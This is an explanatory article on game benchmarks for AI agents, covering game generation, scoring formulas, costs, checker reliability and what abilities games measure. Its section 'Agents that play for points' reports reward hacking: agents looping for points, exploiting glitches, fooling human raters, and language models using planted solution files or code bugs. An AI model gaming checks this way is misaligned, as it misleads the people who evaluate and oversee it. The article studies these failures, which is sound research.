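Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from its description. The code had to follow a common specification that required a pause function, a score and several levels. A language model then wrote a script that tried different actions and looked for bugs, and the model repaired the code until it passed. After that, a person played the game and described in ordinary language what was wrong or missing, and the model revised the game. This continued until the player judged that the game resembled the original and was reasonably engaging.

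The games went through an average of 4.7 rounds of revision, each taking about two minutes. Including the reviewer's other work, an accepted game took roughly 30 minutes of human work, or about 50 hours for the set. This excludes the time spent building the system and the time three authors spent rating every game for seven kinds of mental demand.

The copies seem to preserve the original games. In a later check of ten of them, 25 people played a copy and then watched clips of its source and of an unrelated game. They rated how similar the copy's mechanics were to each, giving the source 85.6 out of 100 and the unrelated game 16.8. Rewriting the games also changes their layouts and levels, so a model that knows the original can't rely on remembered solutions. To protect the test further, the team published only ten games and kept 90 private.

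Much of the saving comes from having a model write the test, which also works for office tasks. But games are easier to review, because an ordinary player can tell whether a game works, while the reviewer of a spreadsheet task has to know the software and think of every valid way to complete the request.

| | Who wrote the games | What people still did | Games supplied | Games used to compare models |
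|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVGAI-LLM | earlier researchers | adapted the engine | 118 | 6 |
| PuzzleJAX | hobbyists | rebuilt the engine | over 2,500 | 12 |
| gg-bench | o1 | checked ten games | 126 | 126 |
| AI GameStore | Claude Sonnet 4.5, copying popular games | played and corrected every game | 100 | 100 |

### Seven models against 106 people

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten of the games for two minutes apiece, so about ten or eleven people tried each game. Seven models played every game three times. The harness paused the game after each second of play and prompted the model for the next second of actions, in five steps of 0.2 seconds. It also gave the model recent screenshots and a notepad. An episode lasted up to two minutes of game time, or 120 requests to the model.

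A point in one game is worth nothing in another, so the team expressed each result as a percentage of the median human score:

score = 100 × (model's raw score ÷ median human raw score)

It then raised any score below 1 to 1 and lowered any score above 10,000 to 10,000. The overall result is the geometric mean, which for *n* games is the *n*th root of the product of their scores.

Suppose a model matches the median person in two games and makes no progress in a third, so it scores 100, 100 and the minimum of 1. The arithmetic mean is 67, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 10,000, or about 22. The geometric mean prevents one very high score from hiding many failures, and each failure lowers it sharply. Scores need a minimum above zero because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, but the choice of 1 is arbitrary. With a minimum of 0.1, the same model could score as low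 as 10.

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 8.5% of the human median by this measure (a table in the same paper gives 8.26%). The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. The results of all seven models fell into two groups. In roughly two-thirds of the games they made some progress, typically reaching 10–30% of the human median, and they beat the median person in a few. In the other 30–40% of games they scored less than 1% of the human median.

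The minimum score therefore affects the headline figure considerably. If a model gets the minimum score of 1 on 35 of 100 games and scores 8.5 overall, its geometric mean on the other 65 is about 27. Lowering the minimum to 0.1 could reduce the overall score to 3.8 without any change in how the model played. "8.5% of human performance" is a fair summary of many failures combined with some middling results, but it doesn't describe a typical game.

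Models did about as badly in games that made little demand on timing, so slow reactions don't explain the gap. They did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules. In a copy of a liquid-sorting puzzle, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another after the game had rejected the move.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The same team later ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, on the ten public games. It scored 12.46, compared with 5.91 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. Both the model and the harness changed, so the gain can't be credited to either alone. With only ten games, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was also wide, from about 2 to 17, and it includes the newer result.

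Such a gap can close quickly, as it did on EBR-bench. When the benchmark launched in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience, and their scores were well below an expert's. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best human players.

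### Paying for players and tokens

Comparing models with people is affordable when the games are short. The human sessions for AI GameStore total about 35 hours across all 100 games. For EBR-bench, which uses a single game, Epoch AI recruited 15 people at $30 an hour for up to 60 hours each, with bonuses of up to 50% for high scores. That could have cost as much as $27,000 before bonuses. Two of the 15 dropped out early.

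gg-bench avoids this expense by using trained programs as opponents. The best model, o1, won 36% of its matches against them, while models without extended reasoning won between 7% and 10%. But beating a program that has practised for a million steps is hard to relate to human ability, so the saving makes the score less informative.

Running the models can cost more than making the games. In gg-bench, each model plays each of the 126 games 30 times, for a total of 3,780 matches. This cost Verma and colleagues $6 for GPT-4o-mini, $101 for GPT-4o and $2,547 for o1. The o1 run cost more than twice as much as generating all 1,000 games, and its cost is in the same range as the thousands of dollars that Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate for a full run of SWE-bench, WebArena or OSWorld.

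The cost of running a model on a game rises with every observation and action. In AI GameStore, GPT-5.2 used a median of about 108,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process) on a two-minute game, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used 382,000. At those rates, three runs of 100 games would take about 32 million tokens with GPT-5.2 and 115 million with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also took 12 to 18 times as long as people to finish a game, mostly because they spent several minutes thinking.

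GVGAI-LLM uses 5,000 to 8,000 tokens per step, whether the agent is stuck or winning. Li and colleagues found that losing episodes contained an average of 137 consecutive steps of walking into a wall. At 5,000 tokens per step, those steps use 685,000 tokens and show only that the agent was stuck. A stricter step limit would save money, but it would also end some slow attempts that would have succeeded.

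These costs help explain why so many of the available games go unused. Li and colleagues ran one inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini, on all 118 games, and it won about 10% of its episodes. They compared nine models on only six games. For budget reasons, they left three of the nine out of a further experiment that gave models a record of earlier moves. Earle and colleagues tested language models on 12 of the thousands of games they had collected.

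With long games, it is harder to decide how many runs and attempts to include. A standard EBR-bench result requires five runs of ten attempts, which would take an experienced person 100 to 200 hours. Epoch AI has halved the number of runs in its larger experiments. It has also dropped a version with 18 attempts because the extra attempts were expensive and had little effect on scores.

### Do a hundred similar games make a hundred tests?

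Adding games makes an average score more reliable only if each new game adds new information. If a model misinterprets one crate-pushing puzzle, it will probably misinterpret the next for the same reason.

Statisticians have a standard formula for this problem. Suppose *n* games fall into families of *m* similar games, and the results within a family have a correlation of *r* with one another. The games are then worth about

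*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

unrelated games. To take an invented example, 100 games in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, would be worth about 18. The same discount applies to domain benchmarks, since WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates.

There is some reason to think that the big game collections contain far fewer distinct tests than games. PuzzleJAX removes a duplicate only if its text is identical, so a puzzle with one altered rule counts as a new game. That is reasonable when the altered rule changes how a player should plan, as in Sokoban Match 3, where crates disappear when three are in a row. But a copy with renamed crates or recoloured walls would also count as new, even though it would test almost the same thing.

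Levels of the same game can differ greatly in difficulty. GVGAI-LLM includes two versions of Sokoban with the same rules and similar grid sizes. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its episodes on program-generated levels and 4% on levels designed by people. The human-designed levels tend to require longer plans and more care to avoid irreversible moves. Testing the model on a million levels of the easier kind would not have revealed this weakness.

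The games in AI GameStore are more varied. Ying and colleagues compared descriptions of their 100 games with those of about 345,000 titles in two large catalogues. The closest matches came from 29 of the 31 largest genre groups. The games therefore cover a wide range of subjects, but their mental demands are less evenly spread. Coordination or visual processing is the main demand in 56 of the 100 games, planning in four and social reasoning in one. Memory is not the main demand in any, probably because every episode lasts two minutes. The team wants to add more narrative, simulation, strategy and quiz games. Many of those take hours to play, so each will cost far more to check, run and compare with human play.

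## Are game scores more reliable than other checkers?

A large supply of games is useful only if their scores are right. A checker can wrongly pass an agent that didn't do the task or wrongly fail one that did. Programs that read a game's own variables avoid many of the mistakes other checkers make, because they don't have to interpret text or pictures. But someone still has to choose which variable to use as the score, and agents have repeatedly raised that number while playing badly.

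### Tests, files and web pages

Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they miss any fault those inputs don't trigger. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite earlier research in which agents could pass the tests with incorrect fixes on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Such errors put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard entries in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues also examined KernelBench, which asks for programs that run on graphics chips. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but never the shape of the data, and they overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

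Other checkers inspect the files, database or web page that the agent leaves behind. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The checker passes the agent on these tasks if the database hasn't changed. Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

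On websites, rule-based checks seem to produce more wrong failures than wrong passes. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks, and six experts judged whether each run had succeeded. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% (the share of passes that were right) and a recall of 55.9% (the share of real successes that passed), so they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

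These two figures show how far a checker distorts a success rate:

measured success rate = true success rate × recall ÷ precision

With the benchmarks' rules, a true success rate of 30% would come out at about 20%.

The order of tasks can also cause failures that don't reflect an agent's ability. WebArena's copy of a discussion forum limits how often a user may post. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that posting tasks were much more likely to fail when evaluators ran them one after another.

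### Judging by reading or looking

A language model can judge a run by reading a record of what the agent did. It can recognise a valid solution that nobody foresaw, but it also passes more failed runs. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges, and none reached 70% precision. The most precise, GPT-4o with the final page as text, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. By the same formula, a true success rate of 30% would appear as about 36%. WebArena's own judge wrongly accepted an empty reply on tasks that have no valid answer.

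Newer judges are stricter. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which reuses 292 of the same runs, general-purpose language models had a precision of 77–89% but a recall of only 35–65%, so the model with the lowest recall missed about two-thirds of the real successes. Lowering the probability threshold for declaring success would catch more of them but also pass more failed runs.

Some game benchmarks score progress from the screen instead of the game's variables. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten games from the 1990s. It takes pictures of checkpoints, such as the end of a level, from YouTube walkthroughs. Software reduces each picture, and every frame the agent sees, to a short code, so that similar pictures get similar codes. If the number of differences between a frame's code and a checkpoint's code is within a set limit, the benchmark counts the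 checkpoint as reached. The software could accept the wrong screen if the limit is too high or miss the right one if it is too low.

This method also doesn't count progress between checkpoints. An agent that made some progress but never reached the first checkpoint scored 0%, the same as one that never moved. Zhang and colleagues had to review the runs by hand to tell these cases apart. They concluded that the agents had not got past the very beginning of each game.

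A checker that judges by appearance can also pass a failed attempt, even when the checker is a person. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that behaved unexpectedly. In one, researchers trained a robot hand to pick up objects by having people compare video clips of its attempts. The system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to grasp the object.

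### How GameWorld scores play

*GameWorld*, released in April 2026, scores games without interpreting pictures. It has five tasks for each of 34 browser games, 170 in total. The games include Tetris, Pac-Man, Wordle, Flappy Bird and an imitation of Minecraft. Each task has a written instruction, a numerical target and a limit of 100 actions.

The team added code to every game to report its internal state, such as the score, the level, the player's position or the number of lives left. They chose 233 of these fields by hand, about seven per game. After every action, the checker reads the relevant fields and calculates how close the agent is to the target.

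Agents play through one of two interfaces. A computer-use agent sends keyboard and mouse commands, such as a click at particular coordinates. A generalist agent picks from a list of named actions, such as "move forward" or "jump", and a fixed program turns each one into a key press or click. Both kinds of agent see screenshots and take one action per reply. In the standard version, the game pauses while the model thinks.

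Every task gets a success mark of 0 or 1 and a progress score:

progress = (best score − starting score) ÷ (target score − starting score)

The checker sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Suppose an agent starts with 0 coins, has a target of 10 and reaches a maximum of 6. Its progress is (6 − 0) ÷ (10 − 0) = 0.6, and its success is 0.

If the character dies, the game can restart within the same 100 actions, and the agent keeps its best progress so far. An agent that collects six coins, dies and then collects only two still scores 0.6. One early mistake therefore doesn't ruin a run. But reckless play can also score well, because an agent that repeatedly dies gets several attempts and only the best one counts.

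The team tested 13 models, some of them through both interfaces, which made 18 combinations.

| Player | Success rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Best generalist agent (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) | 21.2% | 41.9% |
| Best computer-use agent (Seed-1.8) | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Lowest-scoring agent (Qwen3-VL-30B, generalist) | 12.4% | 30.6% |
| Novice human | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Expert human | 77.1% | 82.6% |

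The agents often ran out of actions partway through a task. In the Minecraft imitation, one agent failed after gathering 90% of the resources it needed. A benchmark that reported only success would have given that run the same score as one in which the agent did nothing.

The human figures come from only two postgraduate computer science students. The novice had never seen the games, while the expert had studied the rules and practised the controls. With only one person at each level, it is unclear how much of the 22-point difference in success comes from practice and how much from one student being better at games. AI GameStore, by comparison, had ten or eleven people try each game. The novice beat the best agent by 34 points, so a somewhat weaker novice would probably have won too, but one student's score of 55.3% is not a general measure of human ability.

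### Ten runs of the same test

*GameWorld* measures how much its scores vary by chance by running the whole benchmark ten times with two open models, Qwen3-VL-235B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B, through both interfaces. The standard deviation, or how far a single run typically falls from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points for success and between 0.5 and 1.1 for progress. The scores are steady enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but they vary too much to settle many of the places in the ranking.

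| Interface | Model | Progress in the main results | Average of ten reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use | Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 30.4% ± 0.7 |
| Computer-use | Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 30.9% ± 1.1 |
| Generalist | Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.8% | 30.1% ± 0.5 |
| Generalist | Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.6% | 30.7% ± 1.1 |

In the main results, the larger model makes more progress through both interfaces, but over ten reruns the smaller model makes more progress. The larger model still has a higher average success rate, by about one point, so which model ranks higher depends on the measure as well as on luck.

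At the top of the table, Gemini 3 Flash Preview leads GPT-5.2 among the generalist agents by one task, 36 to 35 (21.2% to 20.6%), and by 1.3 points in progress. If each model's score varies by about one point from run to run, the difference between two single runs varies by about 1.4 points, so another run could easily reverse the order. The team didn't rerun these two models, and their scores may vary more or less than those of the Qwen models.

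Reruns on this scale are unusual. Kapoor and colleagues found that evaluators rarely report any measure of spread in agents' scores, perhaps because of the cost. At a limit of $4 per task, one run of the full SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000. When they repeated other teams' evaluations five times, many of the published scores were higher than the best of the five reruns.

However, repeated runs can't reveal a badly chosen state field. If the field doesn't reflect what the task is about, every run will repeat the error, and the consistent scores may make the field look trustworthy.

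### Luck, random play and milestones

Every game score depends partly on chance. In Wordle, for example, a player's first guess may happen to contain the right letters, and Wordle's results were among those that varied most across the ten reruns. Evaluators can fix the random numbers so that every agent faces the same hidden word or sequence of tiles. This makes the comparison fairer, but an agent may still do well because that word or sequence happens to suit it.

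The main results of *GameWorld* don't include a random-play baseline, which would show how much an agent could score by pressing buttons blindly. Such a baseline could matter a great deal in some games. All 18 agents made between 49.0% and 55.6% progress in the eight runner games, where the player dodges obstacles, but ranged from 26.1% to 56.2% in the puzzles. In a runner such as Chrome Dino, the character moves forward by itself, so part of the progress in runners may require no skill.

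A common correction subtracts the random score from both the agent's and the human's:

skill above chance = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

Without a real score for random play, an agent's 52% progress in the runner games could describe a fairly good player or a poor one. The novice made 72%. If random play reached a hypothetical 10%, the agent would have covered 42 of the 62 points between random play and the novice, or 68%. If random play reached a hypothetical 45%, the agent would have covered 7 of 27 points, or 26%.

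The benchmark's designers also decide what counts as progress. Zhang and colleagues score a checkpoint by how far into the walkthrough video it appears. Two models scored 4.8% on Kirby's Dream Land for reaching one checkpoint, and another model scored 0.9% on Pokémon Crystal for reaching one. The first score is about five times the second because the games differ in length and the checkpoints appear at different points in them. The best overall score in the study, 0.48%, is that 4.8% averaged with zeros from nine other games.

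The choice of target affects a success rate in the same way. If *GameWorld* had set the Minecraft target a tenth lower, the run that reached 90% would have counted as a success with no change in how the agent played.

### Agents that play for points

In 2016, researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat race in which players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. They used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The game counted every point correctly, and the agent scored on average 20% more than human players even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

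In a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of going deeper. The aim of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that it isn't useful as a training signal, so researchers usually train them on the game's points, which also reward killing monsters and collecting gold.

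A checker that reads the game's internal state can also pass an agent that has failed the task. Researchers at OpenAI rewarded a Minecraft agent when an item appeared in its inventory, but a glitch in the recipe book could make an item appear there before the player had crafted it. The agent learned to trigger the glitch and collected the reward for a crafting table it couldn't use, so it couldn't go on to make a pickaxe. The checker read the inventory accurately, but it should have checked crafting events instead, because the game doesn't count the glitch as crafting.

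All these agents learned by trial and error with the score as their reward, which gave them many chances to stumble on a loophole. A language model that plays a few episodes has far fewer chances, but it can still choose points over the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models on text versions of small grid games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of the intended behaviour. Without any training on the games, the models earned high visible rewards and did worse on the hidden measure. Training them on the visible reward widened the gap.

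Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested how often language models take a shortcut when one is available. They gave agents files alongside 21 text games and planted shortcuts, such as a file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. Software recorded each time an agent used one. The 12 models did so in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In further tests on three puzzles, most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Instructions forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't end it.

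Few game benchmarks give agents access to files containing the checker or the answers. A *GameWorld* agent, for example, can only click and press permitted keys, so it can't open either. This is an advantage over domain benchmarks, where agents often need files and a command line to do the work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten domain benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. But restricting an agent to the game's controls doesn't close loopholes in the game itself, such as the lagoon in CoastRunners.

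### Do games settle what counts as success?

Many of the faults in OSWorld's checkers came from vague instructions and from valid solutions that nobody had foreseen. Games largely avoid the second problem because their rules determine which moves are legal, so the evaluator doesn't have to list acceptable solutions in advance. Tetris, for example, counts a cleared line no matter how the player cleared it. Instructions are also easier to write when the goal is a number, such as ten coins.

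People still disagree about unwanted solutions. An office checker may reject good work that its author didn't foresee, and a game score may reward bad play for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra broke no rule when it played the card that Epoch AI later banned from EBR-bench, and one could call that skill. Each ban creates a new version of the test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that small changes to a checker can shift scores and that papers often don't state which version they used. The *SWE-bench* paper, for example, gives no version for its checker. Game benchmarks with hand-written state fields also need to have their versions recorded.

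Game scores are least open to dispute when winning is the whole point of the game and the checker counts only wins. Sokoban can be scored this way, so that an agent earns nothing unless it solves the puzzle. But counting only wins gives evaluators little information about agents that seldom win, as in NetHack. To compare such agents, evaluators have to award partial credit and decide what counts as progress, much as people who write office tasks do.

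## Which abilities do games test, and how can we tell?

An exact game score may not show which ability produced it. An agent may travel far in Super Mario Bros. because it reads the screen well, because it plans its jumps, or because it already knows the level. Calling games "skill-diverse" is a claim about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it does. To look for evidence, some researchers ask people which abilities a game requires, and others check which other tests give similar results.

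### Twelve games and seven abilities

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ORAK*, took 12 well-known video games, two from each of six genres:

- action: Street Fighter III and Super Mario
- adventure: Ace Attorney and Her Story
- role-playing: Pokémon Red and Darkest Dungeon
- simulation: Minecraft and Stardew Valley
- strategy: StarCraft II and Slay the Spire
- puzzle: Baba Is You and 2048

Eight people rated each game from 1 to 3 for seven abilities, and the team published a middle value for each.

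| Ability | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule following | one rule | fewer than five rules | five or more |
| Logical reasoning | one step per action | one to three steps | three or more |
| Spatial reasoning | unnecessary | needed at times | central to play |
| Understanding long text | a few lines | a few paragraphs | more than a page |
| Long-term planning | unnecessary | up to three actions ahead | more than three |
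| Error handling | unnecessary | go back one step | go back several steps and replan |
| Handling chance | unnecessary | some randomness | central to play |

StarCraft II and Slay the Spire are the only games with the top mark for five abilities. The marks describe the agent's task, not the whole game. Stardew Valley lets people farm, fish, mine and explore, but in Orak the agent only has to earn money from crops in the first 13 days. Stardew Valley therefore gets lower marks than Minecraft for spatial reasoning and error handling.

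The scale is rough. An action that takes three steps of reasoning fits both level 2 and level 3, and almost any commercial game has at least five rules. The middle value also doesn't show how far the raters disagreed. AI GameStore's ability profiles have a similar weakness because they come from three of its own authors.

Orak also rates only games, so it can't show that games draw on more varied abilities than computer work does. By the same criteria, fixing a bug in a large code base would probably score 3, the top mark, for rules, logic, long text, planning and error handling, which is as many top marks as StarCraft II gets. It would probably score 1 for space and chance.

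### Street Fighter III and Ace Attorney

Raters judged that Street Fighter III, a two-character fighting game, tests spatial reasoning and rule following more than understanding long text and planning. For the courtroom game Ace Attorney, they stressed understanding long text and logical reasoning. In Street Fighter III, the agent picks from 15 to 20 named moves, such as "move closer" or "high kick", and its score is the share of ten stages it clears.

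These profiles make sense for a human player, but a model may face a different problem. In the text version of Street Fighter III, an image-recognition program locates both fighters, and the harness describes them to the model as "very close", "close" or "far". This does much of the spatial reasoning for the model. A model that has memorised the script of Ace Attorney can likewise skip much of the logical reasoning.

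Park and colleagues tested 15 models. Scores ranged from 1.3% to 91.7% on Ace Attorney, but only from 0% to 33.3% on Street Fighter III, where GPT-5 (19.5%) finished behind the much weaker Llama-3.3-70B (33.3%). When eight models fought one another, Minitron-8B won, although it is a small model that ranked about tenth on average across the 12 games.

One explanation is that Street Fighter III requires an ability that doesn't improve with model size. Another is luck, since Llama's score had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. We can't use the raters' marks to decide between these explanations because the raters assessed the game, not how the models played it.

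### Comparing ranks

*lmgame-Bench* investigates which abilities its games test by comparing how eight models rank on the games and on 20 other benchmarks, which cover factual knowledge, physics, mathematics, coding, vision, language and puzzles. If the models rank in nearly the same order on a game and a mathematics test, the two may depend on the same abilities.

The team measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For *n* models without ties, the formula is

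ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The example below compares Sokoban, played with the benchmark's harness, with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Models with equal scores share the average of their ranks.

| Model | Boxes placed in Sokoban | Sokoban rank | AIME rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8.0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 5.3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
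| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| o1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 8.5, so ρ is about 1 − 51 ÷ 504, or 0.90. (The paper's own table of ranks seems to have its model names out of order, since it puts GPT-4o first on AIME and o3 seventh. The ranks here follow the order in which the main text lists the models, which gives believable results.)

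The paper reports that Sokoban correlates strongly with mathematics and coding, Candy Crush with coding, and Ace Attorney with a language test. Tetris and 2048 resemble puzzle tests such as NYT Connections, in which players sort words into groups. The team left Super Mario Bros. out of this analysis because its scores varied too much.

### Strong models do well at most things

Some of these eight models are better than others at nearly everything, which would make almost any two tests correlate. A correlation between Sokoban and mathematics therefore doesn't show that Sokoban requires mathematics. Recalculating from the published scores and ranks, with the same correction, shows how much these overall differences between models matter.

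| Other benchmark | Correlation with Sokoban | Correlation with Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Aider (coding) | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | −0.28 | 0.25 |
| LiveBench-Language | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (knowledge) | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Sokoban needs no factual knowledge, but in this table its scores correlate most strongly with scores on an exam of expert questions in many subjects, including mathematics. Their correlation with coding scores ranges from 0.95 for Aider to −0.28 for BigCodeBench.

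Some of the pattern supports the paper. Sokoban correlates more strongly with AIME than with the language test, and the reverse is true for Ace Attorney. But eight models are too few to measure such differences well. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.79 would run from about 0.2 to 0.96. Five games and 20 benchmarks also give 100 correlations, so a few would look significant by chance even if none of the tests were related.

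The 20 benchmarks don't include SWE-bench, WebArena or OSWorld, so the correlations can relate games to mathematics but not to the domain benchmarks that the paper criticises.

### Looking for hidden abilities

The second method, low-rank factorisation, tries to explain a large table of results with a few hidden abilities. It gives every model an amount of each ability and every test a weight for each ability. The result of model *i* on test *j* is then roughly

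*x*ᵢⱼ ≈ *u*ᵢ₁*v*₁ⱼ + *u*ᵢ₂*v*₂ⱼ + *u*ᵢ₃*v*₃ⱼ + *u*ᵢ₄*v*₄ⱼ

where *u* is the amount and *v* the weight. A computer chooses the numbers that best reproduce the table. People then look at which tests have large weights for each hidden ability and give it a name.

*lmgame-Bench* labels its four abilities language and general knowledge, coding, symbolic puzzles, and physical reasoning. Ace Attorney relies mostly on language and general knowledge. Sokoban relies on symbolic puzzles and physical reasoning, Candy Crush on coding and symbolic puzzles, and Tetris and 2048 mainly on symbolic puzzles. The paper concludes that each game tests a combination of abilities.

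The names given to the abilities are less trustworthy than the calculation behind them. Many different sets of amounts and weights reproduce the same table equally well, and the paper acknowledges that the abilities need not mean anything to a person. It describes the third ability as symbolic puzzle-solving in one paragraph and as mathematical and spatial reasoning in the next. After Super Mario Bros. was added, the description changed to puzzle-solving and coding. Eight models can differ in at most eight independent ways, so four hidden abilities will reproduce a good part of almost any table this small.

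### Predicting a game from other tests

The third method predicts a model's rank in a game from its ranks in five kinds of test:

predicted rank = *b* + *w*₁ language + *w*₂ physics + *w*₃ vision + *w*₄ mathematics + *w*₅ coding

The offset *b* is a constant, and each weight *w* shows how much one kind of test contributes. The weights can't be negative, since being worse at mathematics shouldn't make a model better at Tetris. The *lmgame-Bench* slides state the underlying assumption that a game rank is a weighted sum of other ranks. This rules out, for example, a game in which good planning helps only if the model can also read the board.

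An appendix to the paper repeats the analysis with knowledge and puzzles instead of language and physics. The fit in the table is the correlation between predicted and actual ranks.

| Game | Fit, first version | Largest weight | Fit, second version | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.93 | coding, closely followed by mathematics | 0.98 | puzzles |
| Candy Crush | 0.86 | physics | 0.91 | puzzles |
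| Ace Attorney | 0.85 | language | 0.85 | puzzles |
| Tetris | 0.83 | coding | 0.94 | puzzles |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.30 | physics | 0.22 | mathematics |
| 2048 | 0.25 | mathematics | 0.73 | puzzles |

Most of the correlations look impressive, but the regression has five weights and an offset to fit only eight ranks. If the ranks were random and the weights could take any value, it would still explain 5/7 of the variation on average, which is a correlation of about 0.85. Banning negative weights lowers that figure, so the better results aren't just an artefact. But a correlation of 0.85 on the same eight models used to set the weights is weak evidence. A better test would be to predict the rank of a model left out of the regression.

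The largest weights also depend on which tests the team includes as predictors. Ace Attorney's largest weight is on language when language tests are included, but moves to puzzles when they are left out, with an equally good fit. Puzzle tests combine several abilities, so a large weight on puzzles may show little more than that the game is a puzzle.

The poor result for Super Mario Bros. probably has a lot to do with luck. With the harness, GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 units of distance over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1,778. Random play averaged 987. Noise like this lowers any correlation:

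observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. If it were 0.25 for Mario and 1 for the other test, their scores would have a correlation of only 0.5 even if the underlying abilities were perfectly correlated. A low correlation can therefore mean that a game measures an unusual ability or that its scores are unreliable.

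The result for 2048 is harder to explain. The published 2048 scores have a rank correlation of about 0.69 with AIME, so a regression that includes mathematics should fit them at least that well, but its fit is only 0.25. The regression may have used an older set of scores.

The abstract of the earlier version of *lmgame-Bench* said that every game tests "a unique blend of capabilities". The version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 says instead that games "align with core LLM capabilities", which is closer to what a correlation can show. The new abstract also emphasises switching parts of the harness on and off to isolate an ability. This method is more direct because it changes one thing while the model and the game stay the same.

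### Tests of one ability at a time

Mathematics and coding benchmarks each require several abilities, so comparing a game with them shows only broadly which abilities the game tests. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) used narrower tests for abilities such as working memory, planning and recognising emotions. They compared eight open models' results on these tests with their results on word and dialogue games, including Taboo and Wordle, and on two large sets of exam-style questions.

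Logical and causal reasoning correlated with success at both games and answering questions. Working memory and emotional intelligence had a statistically significant correlation only with success at games. Planning, which people often say games test well, correlated more strongly with success at answering questions.

The results are suggestive at best. Eleven abilities and two kinds of test give 22 comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance. The team calls this part of the analysis speculative. Eight models are again too few, and they range from 7 to 72 billion parameters, so general strength could explain much of the agreement.

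Another comparison in the same paper avoids part of that problem. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are about the same size and did about equally well on the exam-style questions, but their results differed sharply in several of the games. The games detected some difference that the questions missed, although comparing two models isn't enough to identify which ability caused it.

### Agentick: sorting tasks by ability

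Instead of working out afterwards what a game measures, a designer can build small games around chosen abilities. Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, did this with 37 tasks on two-dimensional grids, released in May 2026. They fall into six groups:

- navigation (8 tasks), such as finding a way through a maze
- planning (9), such as collecting keys in the right order to open doors
- reasoning (8), such as colouring a network so that no neighbours match
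- memory (4), such as repeating a sequence of positions
- generalisation (3), such as working out a rule from a few demonstrations
- multi-agent (5), such as herding sheep or escaping pursuers

Software generates a new layout for each episode at one of four levels of difficulty. Every agent plays the same 3,700 episodes. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random play, and 1 means it did as well as a program written to solve the task, which replaces the human player used in the usual scoring method.

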